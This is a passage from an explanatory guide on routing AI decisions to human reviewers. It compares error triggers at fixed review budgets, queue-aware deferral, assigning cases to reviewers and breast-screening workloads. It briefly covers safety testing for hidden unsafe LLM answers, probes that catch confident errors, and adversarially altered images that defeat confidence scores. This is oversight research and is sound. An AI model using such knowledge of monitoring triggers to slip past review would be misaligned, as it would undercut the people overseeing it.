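The retailer can compare triggers on the 1,000 labelled requests from the confidence test. Suppose the 100 requests with the lowest confidence contain 28 of the 50 errors, and the lowest 70 contain 24. The last 30 reviews then catch only 4. The retailer tries using those 30 reviews for an input flag instead, which selects requests where the courier's record contradicts the customer's message, starting with the largest refunds. These reviews catch 8 errors that aren't among the 28, so the total rises to 32. Other ways of dividing the 100 reviews catch fewer errors.

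| Reviews chosen by confidence | Reviews chosen by the flag | Errors caught by confidence | Other errors caught by the flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 70 | 30 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 40 | 60 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The number to compare is how many errors a trigger adds to those the other triggers already catch. If the retailer had kept only the trigger that catches more errors alone, it would have dropped the flag, which catches 20 against 28 for confidence. Judging triggers alone could also lead it to add a redundant one. Running the model twice and flagging disagreements might catch 27 errors alone, but if it picks nearly the same requests as low confidence does, giving it 30 slots changes the total caught by almost nothing.

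The comparison depends on only 12 errors, 8 that only the flag catches and 4 that only confidence catches. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 39% of the time. The retailer can get a clearer answer without labeling thousands more requests. The policies agree on 70 reviews a day, so it can review both sets of 30 on which they differ for a few days and compare the errors found. If the rates hold, four days will give about 32 errors that only the flag catches and 16 that only confidence catches, a gap that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the policies were equally good. The 30 extra reviews a day would cost $480 in total over the four days.

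The retailer should also test the winner on requests it didn't use in the comparison. If it tries twenty flags on the same 50 errors, one will probably look good by luck.

Existing error records can bias the comparison. Suppose the retailer has been escalating by confidence and has no random sample. Its records contain only the 28 errors that reviewers caught and the 6 that customers complained about. The confidence trigger then seems to catch 28 of 34 errors, or 82%, when the true figure is 56%. A new flag would look useless because most of the errors it would find aren't in the records.

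### An unusual input is not an error

Much of the research on detecting unusual inputs is a poor basis for comparing triggers because it doesn't measure whether detectors catch a model's mistakes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues point out that researchers usually justify these detectors as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, then test whether they can tell new data from old. For example, a classifier that sorts pictures of apes and bears may correctly label an ape from a breed that wasn't in its training data and mislabel an ordinary bear. A detector that flags the ape and passes the bear gets a perfect score on the usual test, even though it sends a correct label for review and misses an error.

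*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports that networks outlined organs and tumours less accurately, on average, when the scans differed from the training data, although they handled some of these unusual scans well and failed on several ordinary ones.

Jaeger and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, that scores every method on the classifier's actual errors. It uses wildlife photos, tissue images, house numbers and three collections of everyday pictures, and it changes them in several ways:

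- **Sub-class shift:** the class is familiar but the variety isn't, like the new breed of ape.
- **Corruption:** 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths.
- **New classes:** the right answer isn't among the classifier's options. The new class can be close to the old ones (a meerkat shown to the ape-and-bear classifier) or far from them (a house number).

The measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. It is the average of the error rates among the most confident decision, the two most confident, and so on until all the decisions are included, and lower is better. If one of four decisions is wrong and it ranks last in confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the average is 0.06. If the wrong decision ranks third, the average is 0.15, and if it ranks first, it is 0.52. Traub and colleagues later criticised this kind of average for giving confident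 errors too much weight, as the jump to 0.52 illustrates.

Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because some confidence methods also change the classifier. A method called ConfidNet ranked errors better than one that averages 50 runs of the network, each with random parts switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, leaving fewer errors to find, and it scored better on AURC.

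No method from the literature beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range of tests. On some tests, the best version averaged that probability over the 50 runs. The table compares the maximum softmax probability with Mahalanobis distance, the atypicality score from the section on unusual inputs. The figures are AURC in per cent for a vision transformer, the more accurate of the study's two kinds of network on most of the data.

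| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos like the training data | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Wildlife photos, sub-class shift | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Tissue images, sub-class shift | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Everyday pictures in 100 classes, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| The same 100 classes, with similar new classes added | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| House numbers, with some digits missing from training | 14.7% | 12.4% |
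| Wildlife photos, with some species missing from training | 26.7% | 36.0% |

The distance score did better on some new classes and worse on nearly everything else. The new-class tests also favour it slightly, because the researchers removed the classifier's ordinary errors from them to focus on the new classes. This suggests that the retailer might use a distance score to fill a few slots in the month it starts selling laptops, but probably not in an ordinary month.

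Rounding can make the winning score worse at detecting errors. A very confident network's top probability often rounds to exactly 1, which leaves many cases tied. On one collection, the vision transformer's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit. An engineer who computes confidence from a classifier should use 64-bit precision before comparing the score with anything else.

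### Why newer detectors looked better

*ImageNet-OOD*, by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), helps explain how detectors could improve on the usual test without getting better at catching errors. The researchers collected 31,807 pictures from 637 classes missing from the standard ImageNet training data. They removed ambiguous pictures, such as violas that people can't tell from violins. They then measured the AUROC of nine scores on 13 networks, once for finding the new classes and once for finding errors, counting every picture of a new class as an error.

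| Score | Finding new classes | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Max-Cosine, the best of the newer scores | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.593 | 0.550 |

Max-Logit, which uses the network's largest raw output before it is converted to a probability, was better than the softmax score at finding new classes but worse at finding errors. Yang and colleagues traced this to pictures from familiar classes that the network had misclassified. Max-Logit ranked the new classes no lower in confidence than the softmax score did, but it ranked those misclassified pictures higher. On the usual test this counts as an improvement because the pictures come from familiar classes, even though a reviewer would want to see them.

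The newer scores also react to changes that don't matter. When the researchers zoomed in on a photo of an ostrich, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence. But a detector called ViM, which had rated the original photo more familiar than 99% of the new-class pictures, rated the zoomed version more familiar than only 62% of them. An operator using such a score would send correct decisions to reviewers because of how somebody framed a photo.

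Both benchmarks compare scores individually, so they show which trigger to use if an operator can have only one, but not what a distance score would add in the last 30 slots after confidence had filled the first 70. A weak score can still help there if it finds different errors, though one with an AUROC of 0.55 is unlikely to help much.

The ranking of methods isn't settled either. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that the ranking changes with the data, the network and the training method. An operator can use the softmax score as a baseline, but can't rely on a published table to choose the best alternative.

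### When an extra check helps

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) changed each image slightly in six ways, such as a small rotation or a little blur, and checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same. On unaltered test data, this consistency score detected errors less well than the maximum softmax probability in every family of networks, with a gap of 0.057 in AUROC for one family. The consistency check also took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

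When a small change to an image flips a classifier's answer, the flip mainly shows that the top two classes had close scores, which the confidence score had already shown. A classifier gives each class a raw score and picks the highest, and changing the image moves these scores. Kalita and Singh prove that the answer can flip only if the gap between the top two scores is at most √2 times the size of the movement. If the gap is 3 and the movement is 2, the limit is about 2.8, so the answer can't flip. The size of the movement could still add information if it were larger on wrong answers, but among images with similar gaps it predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

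The check did help where something had distorted the confidence score. When an attacker had altered images to cause misclassification, consistency separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence scored 0.37, worse than guessing. Consistency also did better than the gap between the top two scores on images with added noise, but not on images changed in other ways. Language models may behave differently, since moving the answer options along by one place did improve on the model's entropy in Khan and T's test.

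A model's confidence can become less useful for detecting errors in a new setting, even as errors become more common. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, trained a classifier mostly on images from dermatoscopes, the magnifiers that skin doctors use, and tested it on 1,376 smartphone photos. Accuracy fell from 82% on the original kind of image to 66% on the photos, and the AUROC for detecting errors from confidence fell from 0.818 to 0.695.

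The classifier was also given 362 images of conditions it had no label for, so every answer was bound to be wrong. Its confidence separated these from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.502, where 0.5 is chance. The best of three scores, all based on the classifier's own output, reached 0.599. A simple input check, such as the one for unknown product codes, can catch this kind of failure.

Combining several output scores worked better than confidence alone on the smartphone photos. Shakir and colleagues set each policy's threshold on the original images and left it unchanged. With the combined score, the classifier kept 11.5% of the smartphone cases and got 93% of those right. With confidence alone, it kept 7.4% and got 86% of those right. The combined score had no advantage on the original images. Results varied by about four percentage points between training runs, so the gain needs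 to be replicated.

### Missing data and drift

Under Doku's condition, raising the confidence threshold always helps only if no band of scores is more accurate than everything above it. Suppose the retailer's model decides 100 requests in a middle band with 96% accuracy and 400 above it with 94%. Sending the middle band to reviewers lowers the model's accuracy on the requests it still decides from 94.4% to 94%. An operator can check for this by sorting labelled cases into five or ten bands of confidence and comparing their accuracy.

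Some inversions come from a badly built score. On advertising data, Doku's hand-tuned score sorted shoppers into low, medium and high bands, but shoppers in the low band bought more often than those in the medium band (9.3% against 6.9%). Fitting a logistic regression to the same features put the bands in the right order.

Drift is harder to repair. Doku tested a model that predicts how people will rate films and used the number of past ratings for the person or the film as the confidence score, although this count is an input trigger. The table gives the typical error, in stars, of the predictions that remain after the system withholds those with the lowest confidence scores.

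| Predictions withheld | New users, by count | Later ratings, by count | Later ratings, at random | Later ratings, by disagreement among five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.026 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.028 | 1.001 |

For new users, the problem was missing data. The number of ratings measured that, so withholding more predictions always reduced the error. Later ratings by existing users were hard to predict because people's tastes had changed. A film with thousands of ratings looked safe even if those ratings were out of date, and withholding the quarter of predictions with the lowest counts left a larger error than withholding a quarter at random.

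Updating the thresholds with recent data didn't help, because the ranking itself was wrong. Using the time since the last rating instead of the number of ratings made the curve much flatter, with an error of 1.018 at 25%. Adding the number of ratings back made the result worse again. The best signal was disagreement among five copies of the model trained from different random starts.

The retailer might face both problems in the same week. A trigger based on the number of past refunds on record for each product would correctly flag the new laptops, but it would miss a popular coat whose refund requests have changed because a fraud ring has started buying it.

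An operator might instead train a classifier to recognise the kinds of cases the model got badly wrong before. Doku labelled the 5% of training predictions with the largest errors as exceptions and trained a classifier to find them. Its AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was about 0.71 on the training data and between 0.61 and 0.62 on the three test sets, covering later ratings, new users and new films.

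Drift may not explain the whole fall. The film model learned from the training ratings, so its errors on them were probably smaller than its errors on new ratings, and of a different kind. A fairer test would compare its errors on unseen ratings from the training period with its errors on later ratings. Doku's evidence about drift also comes mainly from one collection of film ratings. Even so, a retailer that trains a rule on January's errors should test it on February's before using it to fill any review slots.

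### A signal that hardly varies can't help

Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, ran an equal-budget comparison with a clear result. Their model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than 72 hours. They combined its confidence (C) with a score for the quality of its explanation (E) and one for agreement with clinical guidelines (S), and let the system act without review if

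0.60C + 0.44E + 0.16S ≥ 0.70.

The model was wrong about 222 of 1,000 test patients, and this rule sent 235 cases to a person. For comparison, the researchers then sent the same number of cases chosen once by confidence alone and once at random.

| How the rule chose 235 patients | Errors sent to a person | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, explanation and guidelines | 81 | 141 |
| Confidence alone | 82 | 140 |
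| Random, average of 1,000 draws | 52 | 170 |

The combined rule and confidence alone gave the same result for 99.4% of patients. When Yu and colleagues used a search on training data to set the weights, all the weight went to confidence.

The two added scores barely changed from one patient to the next, so adding them to confidence could hardly change the order of the patients. Confidence had a standard deviation of 0.113, the explanation score 0.011 and the guideline score 0.004. After weighting, confidence moved the total about 14 times as much as the explanation score and over 100 times as much as the guideline score. The result therefore doesn't show that nothing improves on confidence.

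The scores were also poor measures of what they were meant to capture. Physicians' ratings of the explanations' usefulness didn't correlate with the explanation score, and the explanations had faults, such as labeling Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius. The guideline score used simplified statements instead of real guidelines. The study is therefore good evidence against these two scores but weak evidence about input features in general. Confidence alone missed 140 of the 222 errors, so there were many left for another trigger to catch.

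The retailer can spot such a signal by checking how its scores are distributed, as it did with stated confidence.

### Finding hidden failures from the prompt

The most direct recent evidence that inputs can predict a language model's failures comes from safety testing. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt with a 1% chance of a bad answer will pass five runs in a row about 95% of the time.

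One study ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and then ran every prompt another 150 times. Of the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in the first five runs, 16.0% later produced at least one from Qwen and 3.8% did from Gemma.

To predict which ones, the researchers trained a classifier on the five-run results, using an embedding of each prompt and 35 simple text features, such as length, readability and negations. It scored each prompt after being trained only on prompts with other intents. The top tenth of prompts by score contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

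A simpler method did nearly as well. It ranked prompts by their average similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, and found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as chance for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma. The retailer can do the same without training anything, by scoring each new request on its similarity to requests the system got wrong. Unlike an atypicality score, this score can flag an ordinary request. Choosing the longest prompts was less reliable, since it did better than chance for Gemma but worse than chance for Qwen.

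Broadwater and Broadwater didn't compare their ranking with the models' confidence, so we can't tell from their study whether prompt features would find errors that confidence misses. They designed the method to decide which prompts to test more heavily, not which live answers to escalate. The failures were unsafe answers rather than wrong decisions. The automatic judge that labelled them agreed with a person on only 80% of a sample of 200.

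### Language models at the same review load

Few published studies compare triggers for language models while holding the number of reviews fixed, and those that do mostly leave out input triggers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) comes closest. It compares output confidence with probes of the model's internal state as ways to choose 10% to 30% of a model's answers to financial questions for review. On the models most prone to commit to wrong answers, the probes caught more errors than output confidence did at every review percentage tested.

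The gap was widest on errors that the models made confidently. With 20% of answers under review, triggers based on the output caught 7% to 25% of these errors and the probes caught 26% to 40%. A confidence trigger is bound to do badly on confident errors, but some did worse than random selection, which would catch about 20%.

*Confidently Wrong* also tests a divided budget like the retailer's, where the first reviews go to visibly uncertain answers and the rest go to the answers the probe rates worst. At the 20% budget, this gained between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no gain. For one model, the policy used output scores to choose 80% of the reviews and caught fewer confident errors than the probe did alone (16% against 26%). The retailer's gain from 28 to 32 is therefore possible, but adding a second signal won't necessarily produce it.

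*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how many errors a trigger based on confidence alone catches when a model judges whether a text is positive or negative about a particular person or organisation. Escalating the least confident 10% of cases caught 31% of the errors, and escalating 50% caught 83%. The invented trigger in the retailer example is very good by comparison, since it catches 56% of errors in 10% of requests. In the paper, the doubtful cases went to a second model instead of a person. Some of the replacement methods that corrected the most errors also made many correct answers wrong, which is another reason to count the errors that remain after review.

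Two triggers can catch the same number of errors, but reviewing one set may do more good than reviewing the other. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares ranking answers by their chance of being wrong with ranking them by how much a review would achieve, given the harm, the cost and whether a reviewer could fix the problem. At a 20% budget, the two rankings were nearly tied on exposure to wrong answers. The second ranking did better on another measure, but that measure depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

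FD-Shifts and *ImageNet-OOD* tested computed confidence in image classifiers, so an operator can't apply their results to a language model that outputs "90% confident". In language models, whether computed or stated confidence performs better varies from study to study. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.76 for the probabilities of the answer's tokens and 0.74 for stated confidence. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of translation errors, entropy had the best AUROC for Aya23, while stated numbers did better for Llama3-70B. The retailer should compare both as separate triggers.

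Matsnev's control is the closest thing to a direct comparison for agents. On household tasks, counting steps predicted failure better than the agents' combined confidence did. Matsnev compared AUROCs in this control, not the number of errors caught in a fixed number of reviews.

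## Match the number of escalations to the reviewers available

So far the retailer has had a fixed budget of 100 reviews a day, but that number has to be based on staff time. Suppose four reviewers each have five hours a day for reviews after appeals, training and breaks, and an average review takes 12 minutes. Together they have 1,200 minutes, enough for 100 reviews. To estimate the average, the retailer should time reviews of escalated requests rather than random ones, because a good trigger selects harder cases. If those take 15 minutes each, the budget is only 80 reviews.

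### Leave some slack

A team that can review 100 requests a day can't cope with an average of 100 escalations a day, because a fixed threshold applied to live requests doesn't escalate the same number every day. If each of 1,000 daily requests has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, the count will exceed 110 about one day in seven, even if nothing about the requests has changed.

The simplest queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary at random, and that one team works through the cases in order. If the team can handle μ cases a day and λ arrive, the average time from escalation to decision is

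1 / (μ − λ) days.

Multiplying this by the number of arrivals gives the average number of cases waiting or under review.

| Escalations a day (team can handle 100) | Average time to a decision | Cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 98 | 0.5 days | 49 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

If a team can review 100 cases a day, going from 90 escalations a day to 98 adds 9% to the work and makes customers wait five times as long. After a busy morning, the team has room to catch up on ten extra cases a day at 90 escalations, but only two at 98. At 105 a day the team never catches up, and after 20 working days it has a backlog of about 100 cases.

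The model is crude, but better ones produce similar results. With four reviewers working in parallel, the times at 90 and 98 escalations are 0.12 and 0.52 days. If every review took exactly the same time, a single team would need about 0.26 days at 98 escalations. A standard checklist that made review times more uniform could therefore help a lot, though less than cutting escalations to 90.

The retailer could avoid the problem by holding all requests until the evening, ranking them, and sending exactly 100 to its reviewers. But then every customer would have to wait, and this wouldn't work for an agent that needs permission mid-task. A compromise is to set the live threshold to produce about 85 escalations, list the next-ranked requests, and hold their refunds for a few hours. Reviewers who have time left in the afternoon can work through that list.

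### Several triggers, one budget

As with the laboratory checks, triggers that each fit the budget can exceed it together. Suppose low confidence flags 70 requests a day, conflicting records flag 60, atypicality flags 40 and the stakes rule flags 5. If the system escalates whenever any trigger fires, reviewers will get about 165 requests a day if the triggers fire independently, 70 if they overlap as much as possible, and 175 if they never overlap. The separate rates don't determine the total, so the retailer should run all the triggers together on a few past weeks of requests and count the escalations.

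Requiring two triggers to fire would reduce the number of escalations, but it would miss the errors that only one trigger finds, which were the reason for adding a second trigger. Fixed quotas for each trigger are safer. The retailer might reserve 5 reviews for the stakes rule, 65 for confidence and 30 for conflicting records, and give any unused slots to the other triggers.

It could also score every flagged request by the expected saving per minute of review. This requires a probability of error for each flag, which it can estimate from how often the model was wrong on past requests with the same flag. Reviewing the missing parcel described earlier saves $10 on average and takes 12 minutes. A disputed laptop repair has $200 at stake, and the model has a 0.90 chance of getting it right while a reviewer has a 0.98 chance, so a review saves $16 on average but takes 30 minutes. An hour spent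 on parcels therefore saves $50 and an hour spent on laptops saves $32, even though each laptop review saves more.

Reviews required by law should get a slot regardless of their rank. The retailer also needs to decide in advance what happens to flagged requests that don't get a slot, or the software will apply its default. For example, the retailer could pay requests for small amounts and hold those for larger amounts until the next day.

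### Let the backlog change the threshold

A fixed threshold does not change with the number of cases waiting for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) addresses this problem for social platforms, where posts keep doing harm while they wait. Its rule sends a post to a person if the loss that a review would avoid, multiplied by a weight, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. In a simulation where the number of reviewers regularly fell from nine to two, this rule did much better than five rules that ignored the queue, including one that adjusted for expected arrivals and staffing.

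Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, applied the idea to a language model backed by human experts. In their model, a question arrives, the language model answers it with some level of confidence, and the system either gives that answer or adds the question to the experts' queue. The system pays for each wrong answer it gives, for each review, and for every question in the queue in every round. Escalating a question therefore costs the review itself plus the extra waiting it causes, including for questions that arrive later. If this total is M and an error costs c_w, the system should escalate when the model's chance of being right is below

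1 − M / c_w.

This is the retailer's old threshold with the cost of waiting added to the cost of the review. When a case joins b others in the simple queue above, it adds waiting by keeping the queue one case longer until it next empties, which takes (b + 1)/(μ − λ) days on average. Suppose 90 escalations a day keep arriving and each day of waiting costs the retailer $1 per case in goodwill.

| Cases already in the queue | Extra days of waiting, over all cases | Cost of escalating one more | Threshold |
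|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | $4.10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 2.1 | $6.10 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 5.1 | $9.10 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10.1 | $14.10 | 0.65 |

The true optimum falls less steeply, because the retailer would also escalate fewer later requests while the queue was long. Requests where an error would be expensive lose hardly any protection. If an error would cost $4,000, the threshold is still above 0.996 with 100 cases in the queue.

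The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It can learn this only from questions it escalates, and only after an expert has answered them. A system that used the plain average of past results could stop escalating at one confidence level after a few lucky answers, and never get the evidence to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues' policy, KL-PBD, instead uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. It therefore escalates more cases at confidence levels with few reviews, but fewer of them when the queue is long.

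They tested it in simulations that used small Qwen models' real answers to mathematics and medical exam questions. The confidence level was how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. One question arrived per round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. For Qwen3-4B on 100,000 medical questions, the table gives the extra penalty compared with the best policy when the model's accuracy is known from the start.

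| Policy | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| KL-PBD, less cautious version | 40 |
| KL-PBD | 100 |
| Same queue rule, using plain averages | 2,237 |
| Same queue rule, trusting the confidence score | 2,579 |
| Learns accuracy but ignores the queue (better of two versions) | 5,248 |

Ignoring the queue added more cost than any other mistake here. On eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the policies that ignored it had at least 24 times the extra cost of the less cautious KL-PBD. The exception was a set of school mathematics problems that the model got 95% right, so it rarely needed an expert and the queue was nearly always empty. When Saketos and colleagues made the experts fast enough to finish every question before the next arrived, the advantage of accounting for the queue disappeared.

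Trusting the confidence score did badly on the medical questions because agreement among answers was a poor predictor of whether they were right. On one set where the score was nearly calibrated, trusting it did slightly better than either version of KL-PBD. A retailer that has already tested its confidence score may not need the learning part of the policy.

Escalating fewer cases to shorten the queue also lets more errors through. In a separate test on artificial data, raising the penalty for waiting a hundredfold cut the share of questions escalated from 50% to 23%, and the share answered correctly fell from 91% to 81%. The simulated experts were always right and took no longer on hard questions, unlike real reviewers. I expect a real system to gain from adjusting escalations to the length of its queue, but by less than a factor of 24.

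### Share the cases among reviewers

A retailer with several reviewers has to decide who gets which case. Sending each case to the best person for it can use up that person's time on cases someone else could handle almost as well. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one more case. Ana has a 0.95 chance of being right about a missing parcel, and Ben has a 0.93 chance. For a stained shirt, their chances are 0.90 and 0.60. If the parcel arrives first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the shirt, and the two will make 0.45 errors on average. Swapping the cases cuts that to 0.17.

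Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that looks for such swaps. One model estimates the chance that the AI is right about a case, and another estimates the chance for each person. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once, keeping each person within a caseload limit that an operator can change every day without retraining the models. The second model can be trained on records with only one person's decision per case, which is what most companies have.

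In tests on bank account applications, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. But the nine fraud analysts were simulated, and each of them received about a tenth of the flagged applications, as did the AI, so the analysts handled about nine tenths in total. The retailer has enough people to handle only a tenth of its requests, so it shouldn't expect the same gain.

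Assigning cases in batches doesn't suit requests that need an immediate answer. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, assign cases one at a time. They give each person or model a "shadow price", which the system subtracts from their expected accuracy when their time is scarce. Each case goes to the person or model with the highest remaining score. They prove that, with the right shadow prices, this is the best way to assign cases when each person or model must handle a fixed share of the work.

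The system keeps a running count for each reviewer, which determines how much more accurate than the AI they must be to get the next case. If a reviewer should get 10% of the cases, the count rises by 0.9 for each case they get and falls by 0.1 for each case they don't, but never below zero. Three cases in a row raise the count from zero to 2.7. If each unit adds 5 percentage points to the required margin, the reviewer must be 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI to get a fourth.

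This keeps the shares right in the long run, but the count isn't a real queue and doesn't account for a reviewer who goes home ill. The shares are also targets, so the reviewer gets 10% of the cases even in a week when the AI needs less help. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds accumulated workload to the rule, assuming that a person's accuracy changes as they handle more cases, and sets upper and lower limits on that workload.

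### Workload in breast screening

The best measurements of what happens when people review fewer cases come from breast screening studies that use AI to remove readings, unlike the studies described earlier, which used it to add them.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a system that decides whether a mammogram shows cancer when it is confident and refers the rest to a radiologist. At two German sites that hadn't supplied training data, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms. When the AI decided only the cases it was confident about, the combined system found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage points more of the healthy women. The AI correctly cleared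 63% of the examinations without a radiologist.

The simulation used radiologists' past decisions and assumed that nobody would overrule the AI when it was confident. It also included only cancers that screening had found at the time, so it couldn't measure whether the AI would catch the others.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that screening with AI reduced reading work by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared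 with 5.0 in ordinary screening.

A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, and it did. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence that a score can decide how much human attention a case gets, but not that people can be removed altogether, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

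In a study of 31,301 women that a Spanish team led by Elías-Cabot published in March 2026, nobody read the mammograms that the AI rated as low risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% compared with standard double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls for further tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, both increases of about 15%.

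That is one more cancer and seven more recalls for every 1,000 women. There was much less work in the reading room, but more in the clinics that examine recalled women. The retailer could overlook this kind of added work if it counted only review time, since a reviewer who asks a customer for another photo creates work for customer service. The detection figures also don't show how many cancers were in the mammograms that nobody read. Finding that out would take the kind of follow-up that MASAI did.

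Some screening teams set the AI's threshold according to how many cases their staff can review. HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* describes a group that used more than 114,000 past mammograms to tune an AI called Mirai to flag as many high-risk women as its clinic could see on the same day. In use, Mirai flagged 12.7% of women, and the wait for further assessment fell from several weeks to about an hour. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes another study, in which researchers set the AI's threshold to produce the same number of consensus discussions as ordinary double reading.

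### Signs of overload

When people get too many alerts, they start to dismiss them. Doctors routinely override the drug-interaction warnings in hospital prescribing software. Many of these warnings should be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In the study of 49 laboratories described earlier, a technician who dismissed every delta-check alert unread would have been right in about 95% of episodes. To tell good overrides from bad ones, someone has to recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

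Extra escalations can even cancel out their own benefit. The retailer's example trigger puts 30 errors in the first 100 requests and 47 in the first 400. With 1,200 minutes of staff time, reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each of 100 requests or 3 minutes on each of 400. If they notice 95% of errors in 12 minutes and 60% in 3, they will catch about 28 errors either way. (The next section covers how well reviewers notice errors, including how attention fades during a session.)

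Longer waits are usually the first sign that reviewers have too many cases. The retailer should track the oldest case as well as the average wait, because the average can be half a day even when reviewers have been skipping a few difficult requests for a week. Reviews may then get shorter. If a typical review takes 12 minutes when the queue is short and 6 when it is long, reviewers are probably rushing, since greater skill would shorten reviews on quiet days too.

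A third sign is that somebody quietly changes a cutoff so that fewer cases reach the team. The queue then looks manageable, but the missed errors don't appear on any dashboard. If daily requests grow from 1,000 to 1,300 while escalations stay at exactly 90, the escalation rate has fallen from 9% to under 7%. The policy in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* also escalates less when reviewers are busy, but it follows a written rule that weighs the errors against the delay. The retailer should log every change to a cutoff and who decided on it.

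### When input triggers surge together

Triggers that rarely overlap can all fire at once when the mix of cases changes. If the courier's tracking system fails, 200 requests may arrive without a delivery record. The check for empty fields flags them, the comparison of records can't clear them, and their atypicality scores rise. The model's confidence may hardly change, so a retailer that planned its staffing around confidence scores would get no warning.

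A review team's spare capacity determines how long a backlog lasts. A team that can handle 100 cases a day and normally gets 90 needs about 20 working days to clear 200 extra ones. If it normally gets 80, it needs 10. Limiting how many cases each trigger can send would stop the outage from taking every review slot. Grouping the cases by cause would help more, because one person could find out that the tracking system failed, hold all 200 requests until the records return, and then let the AI system decide them as usual.

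A software update can change the number of escalations, just as a change in the cases can. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammography system on the same examinations. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. A clinic that reads top-scoring mammograms twice would therefore need to recheck both its staffing and its accuracy after the update. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites without affecting care, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the thresholds needed resetting.

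The retailer can run a similar trial before it launches a product line or accepts a new version of the model. For a week, it lets the triggers flag live requests without sending the flagged requests to anyone, and it counts the flags each day. It then sets the cutoffs and the staff rota based on the busiest day's count rather than the average.

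## Check that reviewers notice the errors sent to them

Sending an error to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices it. The number of errors that escalation stops is

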